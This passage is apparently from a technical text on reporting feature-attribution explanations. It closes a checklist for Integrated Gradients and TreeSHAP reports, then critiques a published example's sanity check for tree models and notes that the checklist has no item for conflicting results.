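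| 6 | Mathematical properties that hold or fail | IG scores add up to 8.5; the single drops need not |
| 7 | Steps, samples, random seeds and uncertainty | Number of IG steps; how the analyst drew the random segments |
| 8 | Result of a sanity check | Whether the map changes when the weights are randomised |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | For example, infidelity and sensitivity |
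| 10 | Known failures that may apply | Saturation, redundancy and a reaction to grey |

Sarpong and Commey show that such a report can be short. Their IG example uses a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline and a path of 200 steps. A comparison with 2,000 steps shows that the approximation error is below 1 percent. In their TreeSHAP example, they warn that two of the 14 columns, income and debt-to-income ratio, have a correlation of 0.71.

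The TreeSHAP example also includes a claim to have passed a sanity check with "random weights", but a tree ensemble consists of splitting rules and leaf values. A real study would have to specify which of these it randomised.

The checklist includes known failures but has no separate item for conflicting results. An analyst who follows the combined procedure should add the scores from each fill, the pairs tested and the number of groups never removed. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that removal had no effect or was never tried.
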